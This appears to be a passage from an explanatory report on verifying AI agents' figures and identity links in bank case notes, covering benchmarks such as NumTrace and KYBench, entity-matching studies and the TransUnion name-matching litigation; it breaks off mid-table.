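Filings can change, so every answer must come from a frozen set of 2,163 documents. The researchers derived the correct answers from these documents using written rules. A programmer who reimplemented the rules from the written version got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers. This shows that the code follows the rules, but not that the rules are the only reasonable ones, and 194 of the 216 are the researchers' own choices.

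Each agent works in four stages. It first writes up to six search queries, and software returns the five best-matching passages for each query. It then quotes the lines it needs, chooses a scale and a formula for each answer, and writes a short report with citations. The software evaluates the formulas and logs the output of every stage, so the researchers can see where an error first appears. The Point72 error first appeared in the second stage, when the model quoted one firm's row as the answer for the group.

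Every number in the report then gets three separate verdicts, on value, binding and support. A number passes on value if its digits, and any arithmetic behind it, agree with the source. It passes on binding if it refers to the thing the claim describes. It passes on support if the cited source is an original filing that no later version has replaced, and that filing confirms both the number and its binding. The figure of 256 shares passes on value but fails on binding and support.

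A binding has five parts:

| Part | What it specifies | For the $131,600 in statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose number it is | Marlow Fabrics LLC |
| Concept | What it measures | Cash deposited, less reversals |
| Period | The date or dates it covers | 3 to 19 March 2026 |
| Unit | What it counts, and at what scale | US dollars |
| Scope | How much of the entity it covers | Account 4417 only |

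Other financial tests also check some of these parts. *FinFIRST* (2026) grades whether a search agent found each figure with the right entity, period, unit and definition, and *Fin-RATE* (2026) includes wrong units, periods, entities and metrics in its list of errors. *FinGround* (2026) checks financial answers claim by claim. According to *NumTrace*, these tests give one result for a number and its meaning together, so they can't show how often an agent copies a number correctly but gets its meaning wrong.

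### Errors of concept, period and unit

The Point72 answer failed on entity and scope. The agents also made these mistakes:

| Part | What the agent reported | The right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year, $4,892 million, as all its debt due within a year (Claude and GPT) | $4,955 million, which includes $63 million of bank loans |
| Period | A figure for Microsoft's debt from a first-quarter report, $7,832 million, as the figure for the end of fiscal 2026 (DeepSeek) | $9,227 million |
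| Unit | "$0.54 million" for an amount in a JPMorgan table, which the agent read as thousands of dollars (Claude) | $542 |

The last one passes the value check because that check compares only the digits, not the scale. Form 13F values can be misread in a similar way. Managers reported them in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on, so the same digits can mean amounts a thousand times apart depending on the filing date.

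An agent can report the right number even when it takes it from evidence about something else. One agent was asked about Apple's deferred-pay plan in fiscal 2022 and took a 50% limit from the statement for fiscal 2024. The limit was also 50% in 2022, so comparing the agent's answer with the correct one would not have revealed the mistake. In a case note, the same mistake would produce a false statement whenever the figures for the two years differed.

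### Measuring the errors

For each number i, let Vᵢ be 1 if it passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ be the same for binding. With N scored numbers, the rate of right-number, wrong-account errors is:

rate = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

The term Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ) is 1 only when a number passes the value check but fails the binding check. The rate is therefore the share of numbers that a reviewer would wrongly accept if they compared only the digits with the source.

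The pass rates for value and binding alone don't show how many numbers are copied correctly but describe the wrong thing. Suppose that in one set of 100 numbers, 80 pass both checks, 10 pass only on value and 10 pass only on binding. In another set of 100, 90 pass both and 10 fail both. Each check has a 90% pass rate in both sets, but the rate of this error is 10% in the first and zero in the second. A bank that tests its own agents should therefore keep both verdicts for every number.

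### Results for three agents

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| – in financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| – in deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| – on Form 13F | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
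| – in group totals on Form 13F | 51.5% | 58.1% | 57.0% |
| Share of all failing numbers that were errors of this kind | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

These errors far outnumber copying errors, though the figures in the last row depend partly on definitions. *NumTrace* also counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as an error of concept, but such errors are more like Marlow's faulty query than a mislabelled number. Without them, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%.

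All three agents did worst on questions about group totals. Between 41.9% and 48.5% of the numbers passed on binding, compared with 87.8% to 100% when the question asked about one filer's position on the same form. Group-total questions were 11% of the test but produced 172 of the 394 errors, and in half of those the agent had given one filer's holding instead of the group's. For example, Claude reported that Prudential's group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203.

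The rates for groups are uncertain because the questions draw on only nine groups. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the groups, Claude's pass rate on binding ranged from about 29% to 68%. In addition, 24 of the 60 questions were easier than they look because no other member's holdings counted that quarter, so an agent that always reported the filer's own rows would have been right.

Some errors on Form 13F may come from missing evidence. In a separate trial with standard queries, six searches found every passage needed for 57% of questions, but for only 10% of questions about a manager's three largest holdings. An agent with only one member's filing can't calculate the group total, but it can decline to give one. Claude declined about 17% of the requested answers, GPT about 18%, and DeepSeek 3.3%, which may explain some of DeepSeek's higher error rate.

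The researchers don't rank the agents, because each answered every question only once and the share of numbers that the scoring program couldn't score ranged from 4.3% for GPT to 36.8% for Claude. The agents also had no tools beyond the fixed search, so one that can open whole documents might do better.

### What the expert review found

A financial analyst compared 360 of the agents' numbers with the filings. When the sample is weighted to represent all scored numbers, the pass rate on binding was 88.0% by the analyst's judgment and 90.6% by the program's scoring. The analyst had seen labels from two language models, which may have influenced some of these judgments.

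The program was too strict about copying. The analyst judged 26 of 31 numbers that the program had failed on value to be correct, which puts the true pass rate on value at about 99.7%. The program was too lenient about the binding of group totals. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 totals it had passed and accepted only one of the 59 it had failed, so the agents probably did even worse on groups than the table shows.

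An earlier version of the program was much less accurate. The researchers sampled 224 failures from Claude's results and found that 172 were the program's own mistakes, such as misreading how a period was written. Fixing these mistakes raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. A bank that builds a similar check should have people review a sample of its verdicts before relying on the error rate.

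### The same errors in bank data

These percentages were measured on company filings, so they don't predict how often an agent will misdescribe a bank deposit. A ledger row usually includes its account number and currency, whereas the meaning of a figure on Form 13F can depend on instructions printed elsewhere. The agents in *NumTrace* read the filings as plain text, and the text version of Form 13F gave no unit beside the amounts. But an agent could make the same kind of mistake with bank transactions if the bank exports them without the currency column.

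Mistakes in a SAR also take work to correct. FinCEN's filing instructions (2026) require a bank that finds an error to file a corrected report, fill in the whole form again and describe every correction at the start of the narrative.

| Error | Part of the binding | What the citation has to include |
|---|---|---|
| One account reported as the whole relationship | Scope | Account number; list of the customer's accounts; which of them the query covered |
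| Booking date used as value date | Period | Both dates, with labels; whether the entry is booked or pending |
| Local currency reported as dollars | Unit | Currency code; original and converted amounts; exchange rate, its direction and its date |
| Gross amount reported as net | Concept | Credit or debit marker; charges; the formula |

**One account for the whole relationship.** Statement B describes what "the account" received. If a summary changes this to "Marlow deposited $131,600 in cash", the claim covers every account Marlow has. Suppose a second account received another $58,400 in cash over the same days. Marlow's total would be $190,000, and the wire to Dubai would equal 67% of that total instead of 97%.

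The 14 deposit rows can't show this, because each one is correct and none refers to the other account. The citation needs a list of Marlow's accounts from the customer file, marking those the query covered. The list should include accounts Marlow owns, controls or has used, because FinCEN's form covers all of these if they were involved in the suspicious activity.

An agent can copy a booking date correctly but report it as the value date. Open Banking UK's *Transactions*, part of a standard that British banks use to share account data with other firms, has separate fields for the two dates. The booking date is when the bank posts an entry to the account. The value date is when the money becomes available to the customer or, for a payment out, stops being available. According to the standard, the booking date is also not the date on which the transaction took place.

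Suppose a bank posts a $40,000 transfer to a customer on Friday 13 March, the money becomes available on Monday 16 March, and the customer sends it abroad that day. The money stayed in the account for three days if you count from the booking date (Friday), but it left the same day if you count from the value date (Monday). Leaving the same day is much more typical of an account used to pass money through.

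The choice of date also affects which rows a query finds. The British standard filters by booking date, so a search for 3 to 19 March would miss a payment made on 19 March and posted the next day. For a pending entry, the booking date is only an estimate and the amount may still change, so the citation must also show the entry's status.

**Local currency labeled as dollars.** At the usual rate of 3.6725 dirhams to the dollar, Marlow's wire is worth 470,080 dirhams. If the agent finds that figure in a confirmation from Dubai and puts a dollar sign in front of it, the digits still match the source. A reviewer would probably notice, because the wire would equal 357% of the cash, but the same mistake with euros would be much harder to spot.

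FinCEN wants amounts in US dollars, converted at the rate for the date of the activity, with the foreign amount and currency in the narrative. The citation should therefore include both amounts and the date of the rate. It should also show which currency the rate is quoted in, so that nobody multiplies by 3.6725 instead of dividing. FinCEN's form rounds every amount up to the next whole dollar, so software that compares the form with the ledger has to allow for small differences.

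**Gross for net.** Three correct figures describe Marlow's activity. It deposited $131,600 in cash, its balance was up $3,600 after the wire, and the amount involved on FinCEN's form would be $259,600 if the bank considers both the deposits and the wire suspicious. The form adds deposits and withdrawals, even when the same money comes in and goes out. An agent that copied the form's figure into the narrative as "Marlow received $259,600" would report nearly twice the cash Marlow deposited.

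Amounts in the British standard have no minus sign, and a separate field marks each entry as a credit or a debit. An agent that adds up the amounts without reading that field will get a gross total. Charges can cause a smaller error of the same kind, because the standard records the amount the customer ordered before charges are deducted.

Reports on continuing activity contain another pair of similar figures. When a bank follows FinCEN's 90-day schedule, one box holds the amount for the latest 90 days and another holds the running total from all the related reports. If the agent confuses them, it will give a correctly copied amount for the wrong period.

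### Comparing the claim with the record

Storing these fields catches errors only if something compares them with the sentence. When the agent writes a number, it should also record the binding it intends, such as "Marlow, all accounts, cash deposited, 3 to 19 March, US dollars". Code can then compare this with the fields of the cited record and flag a mismatch, here between "all accounts" and account 4417. The agent should take the intended binding from the question it is answering, because a binding copied from the cited record will always match it.

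Some fields may be missing because the British standard makes the value date, charges and exchange details optional. *VeriFin* (2026), a system that checks financial claims against the machine-readable tags in company filings, withholds a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. A case-note check should do the same when a field is blank, and the agent can then narrow the claim to fit the record. If there is no value date, the agent can write that the bank posted the transfer on 13 March, but not that the customer could spend the money that day.

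The sentence itself also has to state which account, transactions and dates the number covers, because the decision maker may never open the citation. "Account 4417 received $131,600 in cash, net of reversals, from 3 to 19 March" is longer than "Marlow deposited $131,600", but it lets a reader who knows about the second account see that the figure leaves it out.

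## Confirming that a record is about the right person or company

An agent can get every account, date and amount in a note right and still accuse the wrong person. In December 2025, the organisers of a concert for a First Nation in Canada cancelled a performance by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading online that he was a convicted sex offender. According to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), Google's AI summary had combined MacIsaac's details with the criminal record of another man with the same last name. Google has since corrected the summary. MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million, according to Tech Newsday's *Canadian musician sues Google after AI Overview falsely identified him* (2026).

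Statement D in Marlow's note has the same fault, because it gives Marlow's manager another David Chen's conviction.

### How a true record ends up in the wrong file

Shared names are the most obvious cause, but there are others:

| Cause | How it could affect Marlow's note | What would tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | The note attributes another David Chen's conviction to Marlow's manager | Full birth date |
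| Transliteration | A sanctions list spells the name of Orient Weave's owner differently from the wire record | Name in the original script; passport number |
| Reused company name | A Marlow Fabrics LLC in another state once settled a customs case | State and registration number |
| Parent and subsidiary | A regulator fined Orient Weave's parent, and the note reports a fine on Orient Weave | The legal entity named in the order |
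| Merged profile | A data vendor has combined two David Chens into one entry | The separate sources behind the entry |

*Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives figures on shared names. The 2010 US census counted more than 2.4 million people with the last name Smith, and one court estimated that over 125,000 people in the country are called David Smith. Twenty-six last names cover a quarter of Hispanic respondents, compared with 319 for non-Hispanic white respondents, and the CFPB reports similar clustering among Asian and Black respondents. An agent that matches by name will therefore accuse innocent people in these groups more often.

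Transliteration, which means rewriting a name in another alphabet, causes both missed matches and false matches. The same Arabic name can become Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, so a search for one spelling can miss the others. Different Chinese names can become identical in English because the Latin spelling doesn't show which characters the name uses.

Wrongly merged profiles are harder to notice because the mistake happened before the agent started work. OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians, company registries and similar sources into one database. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the database joins records. When an analyst decides that two entries are the same person, software also merges the records attached to them, such as political positions held. One wrong decision can therefore affect several other records.

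In this data, a field can hold several values. If a profile wrongly combines two men, it may list both birth dates, and Marlow's Chen would then match it on birth date as well as name. The agent should trace a profile back to the original court record or list entry and compare the details there.

### Why a support check passes statement D

A human or machine checker that sees only the sentence and the court record will pass D, because the details that conflict with it are in the customer file.

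Splitting D into smaller claims doesn't solve the problem by itself. The registry supports A1, that David Chen manages Marlow, and the court record supports D1, that a court convicted a man named David Chen. Both claims are true and properly cited, but a reader who sees them in the same note will assume they are about the same man.

Chiang and Lee (2024) showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that standard measures of accuracy miss errors that combine facts about different people with the same name. In their main example, a model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man from American football. FActScore, which checks each fact separately against Wikipedia, gave the paragraph 100% because each fact was supported by at least one page. Citation recall has the same weakness.

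Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave language models five passages for each name and asked for a biography with citations. The passages came with page titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which gave the models a way to tell the people apart, but several models still mixed them up. One biography of the explorer John Hemming combined facts about three men and still scored 100% on FActScore.

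The alternative measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one individual. It finds the real person who best fits the group and counts a fact as supported only if that person's page confirms it. The Hemming biography scored 71% on this measure. For models that mixed people up, human annotators' D-FActScores were 8% to 16% lower than the ordinary scores. The models date from 2023, so current ones may well confuse people less often, but the flaw in checking facts one at a time doesn't depend on the model.

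The same method works on Marlow's note. A1, A2 and D1 all appear to describe one David Chen. All three have support when checked separately (100%), but only the two registry claims have support when checked against the records of Marlow's manager alone (67%).

Wikipedia usually has one page per person, which makes this kind of check easy. A bank has a customer file, a registry entry and a court record, and someone first has to establish which of them are about the same person.

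### Recording the identity link

The place to do this is the identity link, D2 in Marlow's case, which should list the identifiers that match, conflict or are missing. Each value needs a citation to the record it came from. For D2, the entry might look like this:

| Identifier | Customer file | Court record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | David Chen | David Chen | Match |
| Birth date | 14 June 1981 | 3 September 1968 | Conflict |
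| Middle name | None given | Not shown | Missing |
| Social Security number | On file | Not shown | Missing |
| Address | Florida, since 2015 | California, in 2017 | Conflict |
| Occupation | Textile importer | Restaurant owner | Weak conflict |

The entry also needs a status:

| Status | Suggested rule | What the note may say |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A unique identifier matches, or the name, full birth date and one independent detail match, with no unexplained conflict | The customer has the conviction |
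| Possible | Nothing reliable conflicts, but too little matches | A person of this name has the conviction, and the bank has not established who he is |
| Rejected | A reliable identifier conflicts, and nobody can explain why | Nothing about the conviction |

D2 is rejected here, so D should come out of the note. The bank should keep the rejected link in the case file with its evidence. Otherwise the next agent that searches for David Chen will find the same court record and may attach it again.

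A missing identifier must not count as a match. If a cropped copy of the court record left out the birth date, D2 would be only possible, and the agent should open the full file before anyone decides. It should also leave D out of the premises for F, the judgment that Marlow's activity doesn't fit its business, because a record that may be about someone else can't support a suspicion.

Some conflicts between records have innocent explanations, such as a move, a change of job or a clerk swapping digits. If two records have the same passport number but give birth dates of 14 June and 15 June, the difference is probably a typing error. The entry should give the explanation so that a reviewer can disagree with it.

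D2 also depends on an easily forgotten link between the customer file and the registry. If the registry names a manager without giving a birth date, the agent has to take the date from the customer file, which works only if both records refer to the same David Chen. If two independent links are each 98% certain, the chance that both hold is about 96%.

A company's strongest identifier is usually its registration number together with the register that issued it. A3 connects Marlow's registry entry to the bank's customer this way. A matching number shows that the bank has found the right entry, but the company may have filed false information in it.

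A parent and its subsidiary are separate legal entities, even if they share a name, an address and a director. If a regulator fined Orient Weave's parent, the note needs one claim for the fine and another for the ownership, with the date on which the ownership held. The reader can then judge how relevant the fine is to the subsidiary. Treating the two as one company would be the same kind of mistake as reporting one fund's shares as its whole group's holding.

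### How much a name or a birth date proves

Suppose 400 people are called David Chen, and a court record shows that one of them was convicted. If a customer with that name is equally likely to be any of the 400, a name match alone gives a 1 in 400 chance that he is the man in the record.

Each further identifier removes some of the other 399. Let N be the number of people with the name and q the chance that a different person with that name matches the identifier by coincidence. When the identifier matches, Bayes' rule gives:

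P(same person) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) × q)

The term (N − 1) × q is the number of other David Chens we would expect to match. Sixty years contain about 21,915 days, so the results are:

| What matches | Other David Chens expected to match | Chance that he is the convicted man |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 399 | 0.25% |
| Name and birth year | 399 ÷ 60 = 6.65 | 13% |
| Name and full birth date | 399 ÷ 21,915 = 0.018 | 98% |

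The middle row matters most for news articles, which often give an age but no birth date. Even when the name and birth year both match, the link is much more likely to be wrong than right, though a reviewer could easily feel sure of it.

The calculation assumes that both records give the correct birth date and that the convicted man is among the 400. It also assumes that births are evenly spread, although names go in and out of fashion. If all 400 were born within 20 years, a matching birth year would give only a 5% chance that both records are about the same man, and a matching full date would give 95%.

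How common the name is can matter even more. For a David Smith, one of 125,000 people with that name, a matching full birth date gives only a 15% chance that the record is about him. In 2019, the CFPB settled a case against a background-screening company that it accused of matching criminal records on too few details, in some cases a name and a birth date.

Location can help confirm a match. If both records place the man in Florida and only 20 of the 400 David Chens live there, the name and state give a 5% chance of a match, and adding the birth year raises it to 76%. This is valid only if the convicted man still lives in Florida. The details also have to be independent. An age of 44 and a birth year of 1981 count as one piece of evidence, as do a city and its postcode.

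The customer may be more likely than other David Chens to be the convicted man, because his company's deposits look suspicious. If he is ten times as likely as each of the others, a matching birth year gives a 60% chance that he is the convicted man, instead of 13%. But the note can't then use the conviction as separate evidence that the deposits are suspicious, because the 60% already depends on the deposits looking suspicious.

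### Why 99% on matched pairs is less than it seems

Software that decides whether two records describe the same person or company does very well in tests. OpenSanctions Pairs has 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. For most of them, a professional analyst decided whether the two records matched. Smith and colleagues used the dataset to compare OpenSanctions' own rules with several language models. False matches lower precision, missed matches lower recall, and F1 combines the two:

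| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rules | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |

The rules can falsely match two people who share a name, country and list. Two men called Khalid Mehmood are on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers, different fathers and addresses in different cities, but the rules gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1. OpenSanctions sets its rules to catch every potential match and has analysts remove the false ones. A bank that used the score without the analysts would not have the false matches removed.

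The language models mostly made the opposite error, missing genuine matches when one name was in Latin script and the other in Cyrillic or Arabic, or when a date or ID number was off by one.

These scores don't measure how often a bank's agent will be right when it searches for a customer's name. In the dataset, 76.9% of pairs are real matches, so a program that always answered "same" would have an F1 of 87%. About a third of the pairs come from the automatic merges that follow an analyst's decision, and all of those are matches. But when an agent searches for David Chen, nearly every record it finds will be about somebody else.

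To see the effect, take GPT-4o's error rates from the same paper. It wrongly matched 0.9% of all pairs, which sounds very low. But only 23.1% of pairs were of different people or companies, so it wrongly matched 3.9% of those. Apply that rate to records of all 400 David Chens when only one is the customer:

| Method | Different pairs wrongly matched | False matches among 399 | Chance that a reported match is right |
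|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rules | 61.6% | 246 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 16 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6% | 10 | 8% |

So a method with 99% precision in the test could have 6% precision in a search. This is a rough estimate, because the error rate would differ for other records. OpenSanctions' software filters out pairs that have nothing in common before analysts see them, so the remaining pairs are hard cases, and some of the 399 might be easier to rule out. But OpenSanctions' records have labelled fields for birth dates and ID numbers, while a news article may give only a name and a city. The test also misses any real match that the filter never paired up, and an agent would likewise miss a court record that its search didn't find.

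The prompt used in the test would be a poor choice for case notes. It instructed the models to answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference, and to ignore missing fields. That makes sense when three-quarters of the pairs match. But if a cropped court record showed no birth date, a model following this prompt would find no conflict and would attribute the conviction to Marlow's manager. For case notes, the default should be to keep two records separate until something more than a name connects them.

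### An adverse-media agent that asks only about the name

The adverse-media agent that Chernakov and colleagues described in February 2026 does not check whether a page is about the right person. It retrieves ten web results for a name and prompts a language model with three questions about each page. The first is meant to establish identity, but it covers only how confident the model is "that this document describes a person named [NAME]". The other two cover how negative the description is and how risky the person's activities are. The 2017 court record does describe a person named David Chen, so the correct answer to the first question is complete confidence, whether or not he is the David Chen in the case.

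The agent then averages the scores for each question and asks for a final verdict on the risk of doing business with "this person". By then, it may be treating pages about several people as evidence about one. Averaging can also hide the customer's fraud conviction. If one page describes it and nine describe blameless people with the same name, the nine low scores will pull down the average.

Chernakov and colleagues tested the agent on four groups, with three language models. The mean risk scores, from 0 to 1, were:

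| Group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Prominent computer scientists | 0.015–0.029 |
| Politicians and other public officials | 0.063–0.087 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167–0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730–0.863 |

The groups are clearly separated, but the test barely measures the risk of mistaken identity, because a search for a leading scientist mostly returns pages about that scientist. A harder test would use ordinary people who share a name with a criminal, and the paper has no such group. It acknowledges that the system may confuse people with the same name, and that a birth date or known affiliations can help tell them apart.

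The agent can already accept those details along with the name, so the first question could include them. For Marlow, the question could be whether the page describes the David Chen who was born on 14 June 1981 and manages a textile importer in Florida, and which of these details the page confirms, contradicts or omits. Only pages confirmed to be about the right person or company should count towards the risk score.

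### How KYBench scores evidence about the wrong company

Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi (2026), in *KYBench*, built identity into the scoring of a similar task. Their benchmark, from the software company Taktile, asks agents to search for bad news about 47 real businesses. Each source the agent cites gets a weight:

weight = entity match × (0.35 × legal stage + 0.30 × credibility + 0.20 × recency + 0.15 × clarity of role)

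If a source is about the wrong company, its entity match is 0 and it adds nothing to the overall score, however authoritative it is. The score also falls by 0.15 times the weight the source would have had if it had been about the right company.

The penalty for citing a record about the wrong company is therefore larger when the source is better. In one of the paper's cases, a Justice Department press release had a weight of 0.93 and a radio network's article had a weight of 0.47. If they were about the wrong company, citing them would lower the score by about 0.14 and 0.07 points, respectively. This is sensible because a reviewer is more likely to believe the press release. For comparison, the best model's average score was 0.529.

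Ahn and colleagues found that entity confusion caused 1.5% of the agents' false positives. Another 69% were real but marginal findings that a human annotator would have left out, such as old reports or unproven allegations. No false positive cited an invented source.

The 1.5% is a share of the false positives, not the chance that an agent gets an identity wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many false positives there were. The test also covers companies, and names like Ozy Media and S'Wich Bistro are far more distinctive than David Chen.

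The benchmark also compares agents with human analysts. A language model with web search scored the reports out of 20, with authorship hidden. Agents averaged 14.60 over 183 runs, and humans averaged 13.50 over 47 reports. One of the largest gaps was in entity precision, which measures whether every finding is about the right business. This suggests that a human search isn't a reliable safeguard against mistaken identity either. But the language model may have given higher scores to writing that resembles other models' output, and the benchmark comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

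Ahn and colleagues recommend sending a case to a human only when the agent's confidence is below 70 out of 100, as it was in 6.7% of cases. But software can be very confident about a wrong match, as with the score of 0.98 for the two Khalid Mehmoods, and under this rule nobody would review such a match. A bank should therefore also consider the status of the identity link when deciding which cases need human review.

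### Showing the agent the other candidates

An agent is less likely to choose the wrong person if it knows there are several to choose from. *mimeo* (2026), a system that turns experts' published work into instructions for AI agents, first runs one web search and uses a language model to judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person. If no user is present, the program stops and requests a detail that distinguishes the candidates. For a bank, that detail should come from the customer file.

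The search tool also has to show every candidate. In the flight-cancellation test by Zhao and colleagues, most of the earlier agents went ahead even when the tool reported a count of two reservations. When the tool listed both reservations instead, only 6 of those 36 agents still went ahead in more than half of their runs.

The wording of the request mattered too. When the count was two, 18 of the earlier agents went ahead in 65% of runs, but in 78% if the user had added that there was only one such reservation. An investigator who asks for "our David Chen's conviction" makes a similar assumption. It would be safer to ask for every David Chen with a conviction, and for the details that distinguish them.

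Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a test of retail service agents. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Task completion stayed close to the level with one customer when the lookup asked for the street and returned an account only if the street matched. A bank's search tool could similarly require a matching birth date before it attaches a court record to a customer.

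Asking a second model for its opinion offers limited protection, because both models can make the same mistake. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, used two Claude models to judge whether pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person. Both models were at least 80% confident about seven pairs, and a manual review found that six were right. In the seventh, both models treated shared co-authors as proof that Kim Jeongheon and Kim Jaeik were one person, although they are two researchers with different Korean given names.

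Criminal investigations contain many false clues of this kind. Relatives share addresses, and business partners share companies, accounts and associates. These details show only that two people are connected, so an agent writing a note could easily mistake a customer's cousin for the customer.

### A credit agency that matched only names

Businesses were matching records to the wrong people long before they had AI agents. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). A salesman said the dealer wouldn't sell to Ramirez because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car instead.

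The evidence against the match was in the report itself, as the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) describes:

| | Ramirez | First "match" | Second "match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sergio L. Ramirez | Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre | Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera |
| Birth year | 1976 | 1951 | 1960s |

The dealer had submitted Ramirez's birth date, Social Security number and address, according to Plaintiff Magazine, but TransUnion's software compared only first and last names. Both links would have failed the rules suggested above.

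TransUnion had already lost a similar case. In 2010, an appeals court upheld a verdict for Sandra Cortez, another car buyer, and noted that the company could have compared birth dates. TransUnion then began requiring an exact match of first and last names, which cut the rate of false alerts from about 5% to about 0.5%. Even so, it could not show that any alert it had sold was correct. When almost nobody being checked is on the list, most alerts can be false even if the error rate is low.

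TransUnion also changed the wording from "match" to "potential match". That doesn't help a reader who can't see which identifiers matched and which conflicted. A case note that labels a link "possible" has the same problem unless it lists those identifiers.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts, and a jury awarded them about $60 million. The appeals court reduced this to about $40 million. The U.S. Supreme Court then reversed the judgment in *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), because only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered the kind of harm that let them sue over the matching. The Court based its decision on who could sue and did not endorse matching by name alone.

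Later that year, the CFPB stated in its advisory opinion that credit reporting and background-screening companies break the law if they match records to people by name alone, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If a source gives only a name, the company has to look for identifying details elsewhere.

The CFPB withdrew that opinion on 12 May 2025. *Regulatory Reversal*, an account of the change by the law firm Hudson Cook, lists it among several withdrawn documents. The Act still contains the accuracy requirement, and the 2010 decision in the Cortez case doesn't depend on the opinion. The bureau had said in its *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching* that the interpretation was not new, because courts had already found name matching inadequate.

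The opinion covered companies that prepare reports on consumers, so it didn't set a rule for a bank's own case notes. But the industry's standard for public records is a useful minimum. Since July 2017, the three largest credit agencies have required a name, an address, and a Social Security number or birth date before adding a public record to someone's credit report. Statement D doesn't meet that standard because it has only a name.

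## Checking automatically that a source supports the claim

Rejecting David Chen's identity link removes statement D from Marlow's note. Twelve of the 14 claims remain, and each must be checked against the records it cites. Software can do much of this checking before a reviewer opens the note.

### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

Wang and colleagues distinguish five questions about evidence: whether a claim has a citation, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether anything contradicts the claim, and whether the answer omits evidence. Case notes need a sixth question, whether the source belongs to the same case, because a genuine identifier can belong to another case.

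| Check | Question | What would fail it in Marlow's note |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation exists | Does the claim have a citation? | E1 has no link to the search log |
| 2. Valid identifier | Is the cited record in this case's file? | A deposit from another customer's case |
| 3. Relevance | Does the record concern the subject of the claim? | The registry entry, cited for the wire to Dubai |
| 4. Support | Could a reader confirm the claim from the cited records alone? | The wire record, cited alone for the 97% |
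| 5. No contradiction | Does any cited record conflict with the claim? | A 2020 filing that names a different manager, cited for "Chen since 2019" |
| 6. No omission | Does the note leave out something that matters? | An invoice from Orient Weave that explains the wire |

Code can run the first two checks on every claim with very little compute, so they should come first. If a claim's source record is missing, there is no point in using a language model to check whether it supports the claim.

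Support is harder to check because it depends on a threshold. Wang and colleagues say a source supports a claim if its content, taken as true, gives enough reason to accept the claim, and people have to decide in advance how much is enough. Suppose Marlow's customer file describes the business as "wholesale fabric, mostly from Turkey". One reviewer might accept this as support for "Marlow told the bank that it imports textiles", while another might object that Marlow could be buying from an American importer. Unless the bank writes down a rule for such cases, its verdicts will depend on who or what does the checking.

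A log can show that the agent opened the customer file, but deciding whether the file supports the claim always takes judgment, however detailed the log is. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for logged links and judged links, because anyone can reproduce a check against a log.

They also distinguish contradiction from invalidation. Two records contradict each other if they can't both be true of the same time, but this alone doesn't show which is wrong. A record invalidates an earlier one if it is newer, at least as authoritative, and shows that nobody should still rely on the earlier one. The reversal entry in Marlow's ledger does this to the $9,400 deposit. A check limited to cited records would miss it, because the agent's faulty query never cited the reversal. Software should therefore also look for later entries that refer to the cited ones.

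Wang and colleagues count a source as omitted if it was available to the agent but supports no claim in the answer. Applied to a case file, this definition produces a long list of mostly irrelevant sources. It can also miss important details. If the customer file mentions that Marlow runs a market stall and the note leaves this out, the file still doesn't count as omitted because it supports F1. Treating each passage as a separate source would fix this but make the list even longer.

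### When code is enough and when a model has to judge

Code alone can check a claim when the claim and the record both contain comparable values. *FinGround*, the checker for financial answers, sorts claims into six types and tests each type differently. For example, it compares a revenue figure with the matching table cell, but recalculates a profit margin from its inputs, using a library of 47 formulas. A small language model then judges whether the evidence supports each claim. When claims were not sorted by type, the share of unsupported claims in the system's final answers roughly doubled.

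The same approach works for Marlow:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
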